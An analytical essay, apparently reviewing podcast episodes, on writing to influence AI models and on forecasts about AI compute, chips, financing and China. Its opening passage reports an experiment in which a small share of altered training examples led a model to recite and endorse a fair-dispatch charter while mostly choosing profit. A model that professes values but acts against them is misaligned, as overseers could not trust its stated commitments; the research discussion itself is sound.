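Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, reported a result that is worse for writers, because a small share of contrary examples largely overrode the documents a model had been trained on. They invented a world in which a model assigns ships to trade routes, and trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens describing dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules. They then trained it on 8,192 worked examples in which following the charter also made the most money. When the two goals later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers repeated the process with 164 of the examples (2 per cent) changed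 to favor profit, that figure fell to 13 per cent.

The model with the altered examples could still recite the charter, and endorsed it in conversation about as often as before. In a related experiment, models that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose profit. Getting a model to memorize a value is evidently much easier than getting it to act on that value.

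These results are compatible with those of Tice and colleagues, whose later training mostly covered misuse, such as toxic content, and rarely the situations in their test. Background text seems to guide a model in situations that later training doesn't cover, and to be overridden where the two conflict. Gwern's best evidence of personal influence fits this pattern. Gwern reports that a mentor figure called "Gwern" sometimes appears in conversations with models, and that the pseudonymous AI writer Janus traces it to Gwern's early writing about GPT-3. Few people were then asking what it is like to be a language model, so that writing had little other text to compete with.

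The labs are also filling those silences themselves. In "Claude's new constitution", Anthropic (January 2026) presented a document that it uses in training and that explains to its models why they should act in certain ways. The document is written for AI models by people who also control what those models learn afterwards. It supports both Gwern's belief that text can shape a model and his critics' belief that outsiders' text will matter less.

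### What other writers made of the idea

Gwern's idea reached a literary audience in 2025 through Dan Kagan-Kans's essay *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening* in The American Scholar. Kagan-Kans asks whether influence on today's models will compound as each generation learns from the last, or fade as models start to reason for themselves. Nobody knows, but the experiments suggest it may fade, at least where companies train models for something else.

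Kagan-Kans offers a version of Pascal's wager about surviving through writing. If a future AI can recreate people from their writing, those who wrote gain a great deal of extra life, and if it can't, they have wasted some time. The wager has the same flaw as the original because it leaves out bad outcomes. A recreated person might be miserable, or somebody's property. Kagan-Kans concedes that people who dread being brought back should not write at all.

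Scott Alexander replied that November in *Writing For The AIs*, on Astral Codex Ten. He is happy to teach models what he knows, though he expects them to manage without him in a few years. He doubts that he can persuade them. If a model averages everything it has read, one essay on atheism will barely change the average, and if it thinks the question through for itself, a superintelligence will go beyond anything in the essay. Either way, he expects companies' own training to dominate. The experiments suggest an intermediate case he does not discuss, in which writing might have more influence because there is little other text on the subject and no later training, though religion is not such a subject.

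Alexander finds the idea of leaving a trace of himself creepy, though he has no practical objection to it. He also worries about imposing his tastes on people in the distant future, who should be free to decide such things for themselves. When someone with good connections at major AI companies invited him to recommend books for a training collection, he couldn't think of one. The invitation counts somewhat against Gwern's premise that outsiders have few other routes, although Alexander is a famous writer.

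The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *Writing for AIs is a good way to reach more humans*, keeps the advice to write for AIs but drops most of the reasons for it. He agrees with Alexander that shaping an AI's personality is pointless, because companies will take control of that if it works. He writes for models so that they will repeat his ideas to people. For instance, when someone asks GPT-5 about unrewarded coordination work in engineering teams, it immediately uses the term "glue work", which the engineer Tanya Reilly popularized. This version of the argument is the easiest to defend, since it requires only that models learn and repeat ideas.

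Gwern has since moved toward more direct methods. In a comment thread on LessWrong, they describe a complete guide to writing a gwern.net essay, intended for language models to read in a prompt or fetch from the internet. A model can therefore use the instructions while it works, without later training. In *Towards Better LLM Creative Writing*, Gwern describes getting "meaningful creative work" out of language models as the common thread in their recent projects.

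### A career outside the labs

So far, Gwern has probably influenced AI more through human readers than through training data. Patel introduces Gwern as someone who deeply influenced the people building AGI, and Gwern did so without ever working at a lab.

Gwern's training came from editing Wikipedia, according to Branwen. They started in middle school or early high school, skipping lunch to use the library's computers, and learned more from editing than from school or college. They would read everything on a subject and then summarize it, and eventually they finished whole articles. Editing also taught them that any mistake was theirs to fix. They drifted away as other editors became quicker to delete detailed work, and they doubt that today's English Wikipedia could train someone the same way.

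Gwern thinks the most underrated benefit of a pseudonym is that readers can't categorize the writer and dismiss the work before reading at least a little of it. A pseudonym also makes retaliation harder. But it protects less than it used to, since Gwern reports that language models can recognize even unsigned comments as Gwern's. Writing a lot for the models makes a writer easier to recognize.

Gwern says they could plausibly have become an AI researcher or a manager at a big AI company. They dropped out of computer science because the Java courses at RIT, a university in New York State, were so boring. Their later essays on darknet markets and behavioral genetics did not make them an obvious hire. Gwern had already chosen to write as an outsider before arguing that writing is an outsider's best means of influence.

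Many of Gwern's essays developed over years. "Evolution as Backstop for RL" is about how crude, slow ways of learning correct cleverer ones. It began as a piece on why corporations don't evolve, expanded to neural networks as Gwern read more of DeepMind's research, and took its present form when they saw pain as another example. Gwern says each step would look unremarkable to anyone watching. They wrote others, such as "The Melancholy of Subculture Society", in a single sitting. Working as an independent writer meant giving up the career they might have had, a good deal of travel, and colleagues. Gwern warns that a person writing alone can be arbitrarily wrong.

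At the time of the interview, Gwern received $900 to $1,000 a month through the membership site Patreon and covered the rest of their expenses from savings, which came from some early Bitcoin. Patel concluded that Gwern lived on less than $12,000 a year, and the episode's title calls this a salary. That doesn't follow, because the figure leaves out whatever Gwern drew from savings. But Gwern was certainly frugal. They lived in a remote area and propped up the bedroom floor with scrap wood when it began to collapse.

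Gwern told Patel that they would move to San Francisco "in a heartbeat" for $50,000 to $100,000 a year. After the episode, Patel persuaded Gwern to set up a donation page. Gwern has since received many offers of short-term housing and a six-figure sum, which is more than eight times their old yearly Patreon income. They began spending much more time in the Bay Area in May 2025.

Patel had argued that proper funding would let more people like Gwern exist. The donations show that many readers were willing to pay but had hardly been asked, because Gwern was too proud to advertise. They are weak evidence that money produces such writers, since Gwern was already famous for their essays when the donations arrived, and donors could judge a long public record, which a beginner doesn't have. The Bitcoin is closer to what Patel wants, because it paid for years of work without an application or a deadline.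 But Gwern is only one case, and Patel interviewed them because the work had turned out well. A funder would also need to know about the people who had the same freedom and produced nothing of note. Gwern doesn't claim to be a model either, and tells would-be writers that this is "not an example they can imitate".

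## Chips, data centers, money and China: the forecasts of Dylan Patel and Jon Y

Gwern argued for compute but left open who would build the computers and pay for them. Six weeks earlier, Dylan Patel and Jon Y had spent much of their episode on those questions. Patel made nearly all the forecasts, while Jon Y mostly wanted to know whether the money would last. Patel's firm tracks data center construction and sells the data, so he knew the companies' plans unusually well.

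### How fast the clusters grew

In Dwarkesh Patel's *How the semiconductor industry actually works*, Dylan Patel put the largest cluster of 2024 at 100,000 GPUs and expected one of 300,000 to 500,000 in 2025. He counted the 2025 cluster as about a million H100 equivalents because its newer chips would be two to three times as fast. He predicted a single site with a gigawatt of power in 2026, and a model trained with 1e30 FLOP in 2028 or 2029.

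He expected each new Nvidia chip to need about 2,000 watts, including its supporting equipment, so 500,000 of them would need about one gigawatt (a billion watts).

Epoch AI estimates the size of large data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements, so his forecasts can be compared with what companies built.

| Year | Dylan Patel's forecast, October 2024 | Largest single site (estimates) |
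|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 GPUs | 100,000 H100 equivalents |
| 2025 | About 1 million H100 equivalents, possibly over several sites | 470,000 |
| 2026 | A one-gigawatt site | About 1.1 to 1.2 million; 1,037 megawatts at another site |
| 2028–29 | 1e30 FLOP for one model | 3.7 million (projected for January 2028) |

The gigawatt forecast came true on time. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, at 1,037 megawatts. That is only 37 megawatts over the threshold, and Epoch expects about a fifth of its power estimates to be off by more than a factor of 1.4. Dylan Patel had expected Microsoft to reach a gigawatt first.

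Dylan Patel's forecast of a million for 2025 is harder to score. No single site had half of that, but he had warned that "one cluster" was a vague term and might mean several sites joined by fiber. The four sites that Epoch lists as used by OpenAI, some of them shared with Microsoft, had a total of 980,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, which is close to his forecast. That total doesn't show whether OpenAI ever trained one model on all of them, and Patel did not claim to know how much efficiency would be lost by splitting training across sites.

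He was too optimistic when he summed up the trend as "You just 10X year on year." Two tenfold steps from 100,000 would have produced a cluster of 10 million by the end of 2026. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year, which is closer to his next remark that clusters would grow three- to sevenfold. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for electrical power doubles only every ten months, or grows 2.3-fold a year. The remaining factor of 1.4 a year comes from chips that do more computation per watt.

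Dwarkesh Patel reacted to 1e30 by calling it "literally six orders of magnitude" and 100,000 times GPT-4. These figures conflict, because six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million. OpenAI never published GPT-4's training compute, but the usual outside estimate is about 2e25 FLOP, which makes 1e30 about 50,000 times as much. The episode description gives the multiple as 10,000. Chip Chatter's *My takes on Dwarkesh's chip questions* noted at the time that the forecast exceeded Epoch's of about 2e29 by 2030.

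At 40 per cent of its peak speed, one H100 performs about 1.3e22 operations in a year. A run of 1e30 operations would therefore need about 80 million H100 equivalents for a year, more than twenty times the largest site projected for January 2028. The 2028 date looks out of reach, but 2029 may be just possible. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100 equivalents around the end of 2025. If that fleet grew as fast as the single-site record has, it would reach 60 million at the end of 2028 and pass 80 million early in 2029, but OpenAI would have to devote most of it to one model.

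Dylan Patel made the target easier to reach by counting everything that goes into a model, including later training, generating synthetic data and some of the compute used to run it. He thought pretraining alone would not reach 1e30. Counting this broadly is sensible given how much reinforcement learning the labs now do, but nobody outside a lab could check the total.

### Bottlenecks and the price of an H100

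In 2024 Dylan Patel expected data centers to limit growth more than chips would in both 2025 and 2026. The hard things to get were substations, transformers, cooling equipment and power delivered to the right place.

He returned to the show on 13 March 2026 for *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* and called chips the biggest bottleneck "right now". Google had asked TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, for more capacity, and learned that it could get perhaps 5 to 10 per cent more for 2026. His earlier ranking of the bottlenecks was therefore wrong for the second of the two years. Power now worried him much less, because companies were generating it with aircraft engines, ship engines and fuel cells. These cost more than ordinary gas plants, but doubling the price of power would raise the cost of running an H100 only from $1.40 an hour to $1.50.

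By 2028 or 2029, he argued, the limit would be ASML, the Dutch company that alone makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. He worked it out for Nvidia's Rubin chips:

1. A gigawatt of them takes about 55,000 of the most advanced wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut. Each goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. Memory and other parts bring the total to about 2 million.
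2. A machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 per cent of the time, so it manages about 590,000 passes a year. A gigawatt therefore needs three and a half machines.
3. The industry had 250 to 300 machines, and ASML could add 70 to 100 a year. That gives about 700 by 2030, enough for 200 gigawatts of chips a year.

Dylan Patel's estimate of 200 gigawatts is probably a little too low, since he left out improvements in the machines' speed, but it also assumes that every machine makes chips for AI and none for phones or laptops. Even so, 200 gigawatts is about ten times what he expected the United States to add in 2026, so output could grow by nearly 80 per cent a year until 2030 before reaching that limit.

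His forecast that the cost of compute would "continue to tank" was wrong. In 2024 an H100 cost $2.15 an hour or less on a six-month contract, down from $3 or $4 the year before. By March 2026 he had seen AI labs pay as much as $2.40 an hour for chips that were no longer new, on contracts of two to three years.

He explained that if Nvidia could make unlimited numbers of its newest chips, the old forecast would have held and an H100 would have been worth about $1 an hour in 2026. But with supply short, the price depends on what a buyer can earn with the chip. An H100 can produce more text with GPT-5.4 than it could with GPT-4, and the text is worth more. He therefore claimed that an H100 was worth more than it had been three years earlier. It is plausible that the chip had become more useful, but his own figures contradict the claim if it refers to rent, since $2.40 an hour is still below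 the $3 to $4 of 2023.

### Who would pay

Dylan Patel compared the spending to Pascal's wager. A company that did not invest would lose everything if AI turned out to matter, while one that over-invested would only waste money. He said the heads of the big technology companies saw it this way, and that some had told investors so. Revenue could come later, because a cluster paid for in 2023 trained a model in 2024 that would earn money in 2025 and 2026, but companies had to persuade investors in time for the next cluster. He expected OpenAI to raise $50 to $100 billion by early 2025.

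Jon Y found the forecast growth hard to believe ("Are you kidding me?"). He thought AI had to become a business the size of smartphones, and that even smartphones had never driven such growth. Chipmakers would have to see real money by 2024 or 2025 before they built factories for 2027. He thought everything depended on GPT-5, which was already late, and that the whole picture was "void" if it failed to impress.

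OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 and announced a round of up to $40 billion in March 2025, most of which arrived later that year. That fell just short of the range Dylan Patel had forecast. OpenAI raised another $110 billion in early 2026, so his forecast was about a year early.

GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, was the kind of release Jon Y had worried about. It led on many tests by modest margins, and so many users missed its predecessor that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days. Investment continued anyway, and less than eight weeks later Dylan Patel was on another podcast explaining a new set of deals among OpenAI, Nvidia and Oracle. The Singju Post's *Inside the Trillion-Dollar AI Buildout* (2025) is a transcript of that episode.

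Jon Y had picked the wrong test, but the general point about revenue was sound. In Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 interview, Dylan Patel recalled that for about four months suppliers refused to sign with OpenAI because it did not have the money, and that Oracle's and CoreWeave's shares fell because of the same doubt. Anthropic then added $4 billion of annual revenue in January 2026 and $6 billion in February, and was short of the compute to serve more customers. Without that growth, the earlier spending would have been much harder to justify.

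Dylan Patel also offered the reassurance in 2024 that the companies paying for AI were the most profitable in history and that, unlike the telecom boom of the 1990s, the AI boom was "not debt financed yet". In autumn 2025, however, Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds and Meta sold $30 billion. By June 2026 Epoch AI had calculated that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. A company in that position has to use up its savings, borrow or sell shares.

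Shares tied to AI fell in autumn 2026, which is consistent with Jon Y's doubts, but lower share prices do not yet mean less construction. Epoch's August study of Anthropic found that financing was unlikely to be the next constraint on frontier compute.

### Could China match a US lab by pooling its chips?

The most surprising argument in the 2024 episode concerned what China's leader, Xi Jinping, could do if he became "scale-pilled". It has four parts:

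1. China has plenty of power and builds quickly. Dylan Patel thought it could put up a gigawatt data center in six months, and could even hide one by closing an aluminum smelter.
2. More than a million foreign AI chips a year still reached China legally. Most were H20s, which Nvidia had slowed down to comply with US export controls.
3. The United States had more chips, but rival companies divided them, and the largest cluster had only 100,000.
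4. So if the Chinese government put all its chips in one place, it could train a model as large as any single US lab could.

On this basis he thought that China, using only foreign chips, could train a 1e27 FLOP model by 2026 and have a 1e28 FLOP model in progress. He also thought China might reach 1e30 first.

The argument is based on the number of chips when it should be based on their total compute. An H20 performs about 148 trillion operations a second at the precision used for the H100 figures here, so a million H20s have about as much compute as 150,000 H100s. Running together at 40 per cent of peak, they would reach 1e27 operations in six and a half months, but 1e28 would take more than five years. The first claim was therefore reasonable, while the second would have required many times more chips.

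Dylan Patel also considered Huawei's Ascend 910B, a chip made in China, and thought there were 600,000 of them. At 400 teraflops (4e14 operations a second) each, their combined peak is 2.4e20 operations a second. Running at 40 per cent of that for a hundred days, they would perform about 8e26 FLOP, more than twice what 100,000 H100s could do in that time. He concluded that China could train a bigger model in 2025 than any US lab. But the 600,000 chips equal only 240,000 H100s, and Epoch's record for a single US site passed that figure by June 2025, so the advantage would have lasted a few months at best.

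Both guests saw problems with pooling chips. Jon Y pointed out that one giant project would attract sabotage, and that the government might put "an idiot bureaucrat" in charge, creating a single point of failure. Dylan Patel worried about firms such as DeepSeek, which was doing excellent work with perhaps 10,000 to 16,000 GPUs and no evident help from the state. Taking chips away from these firms would mean fewer people trying different ideas, and the gain in scale might not make up for that. Patel's objection seems the better one, given how much algorithms and data have contributed since.

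There is no sign that China pooled its chips. A national computing plan spread them out. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) counts 633 large data centers in 2023, a year into the plan. The food delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a twelfth of the number in Dylan Patel's calculation. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines Meituan's claim. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100 equivalents, 7 per cent of the number at Colossus 2, the largest US site. An Alibaba site has 130,000. Epoch's data cover less than half of the world's AI compute, so a hidden cluster remains possible.

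Available estimates suggest that, for a while, China could still have had more compute than OpenAI by pooling its chips. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, cites an Epoch estimate that China had about 15 per cent of world AI compute and the United States 70. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gives the world total for January 2026. Fifteen per cent of that is about 2.3 million, somewhat more than OpenAI's 1.7 million. But OpenAI expected to triple its power in 2026, and China's total is very uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates it from demand, assuming that a fifth of the chips are in use at any moment. Changing that share by one percentage point changes the estimate by 186,000 H100 equivalents, more than twice Horinger's compute.

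### Were the export controls failing?

Dylan Patel thought US export controls worked fairly well on finished chips but badly on chipmaking machines. China could still buy machines good enough to make better chips than Nvidia was allowed to sell it, which gave it every reason to make its own. Each year Washington restricted another input, and China learned to produce it. He would have preferred either a complete cutoff or none.

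Jon Y hesitated to call the controls a failure without knowing their aim, but doubted that anything could stop China's chip industry. When Dwarkesh Patel suggested that the industry's many defective chips were a success for the controls, Jon Y replied, "Success means they stop. They're not stopping." That is a very demanding standard, and if the aim was to keep China well behind in AI compute, events since then support Dwarkesh Patel's view.

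Dylan Patel had multiplied up to 60,000 wafers a month by 50 to 100 good chips per wafer and arrived at millions of GPUs. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, appears to have about that capacity. Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis, later estimated it at 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. Yet Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025, short of the "more than a million" Patel had expected, and will make 1.5 million in 2026. His calculation left out the stacks of fast memory that AI chips need beside the processor. China makes very little of this memory, and part of Huawei's 2026 output depends on foreign supplies that it stockpiled or smuggled.

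Huawei's 1.5 million chips are equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship. In practice the gap is probably wider, since Epoch describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented. If Huawei had only Chinese memory, its output might stay near 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

The pooling argument depended on a supply of foreign chips, which became unreliable. The US government blocked sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and let them resume that summer, but Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying it. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to allow sales of the much faster H200. The Council on Foreign Relations warned that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. But Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had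 fallen to zero.

Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad. Dylan Patel had said in 2024 that ByteDance would take most of a gigawatt of new data centers in Malaysia. The amount of computing power they rent is very uncertain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts it between 670,000 and 9 million H100 equivalents. Even the lower figure is three quarters of Huawei's output for 2026. On 19 November 2026 a US rule began to require licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply Chinese companies with significant computing power. It is too early to know how strictly officials will apply the rule.

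China's strength in energy has not made up for this. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) ranks China ahead in energy and the G7 countries and their partners far ahead in chips and cloud computing. But it rates the two sides' AI models as level, which counts against the view that compute settles the matter. In March 2026, Dylan Patel said Chinese labs had kept up by training on the outputs of American models. He expected this to get harder as US companies sold finished work and hid the reasoning behind it, and the gap to widen as their data centers grew.

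By then he had largely dropped the idea that China might reach the biggest training run first. He thought China would have working EUV machines by 2030 but would not yet be mass-producing them. In his view, China's chance would come if AI took longer to pay off than investors hoped, because American spending would then slow while China kept building a self-sufficient chip industry.
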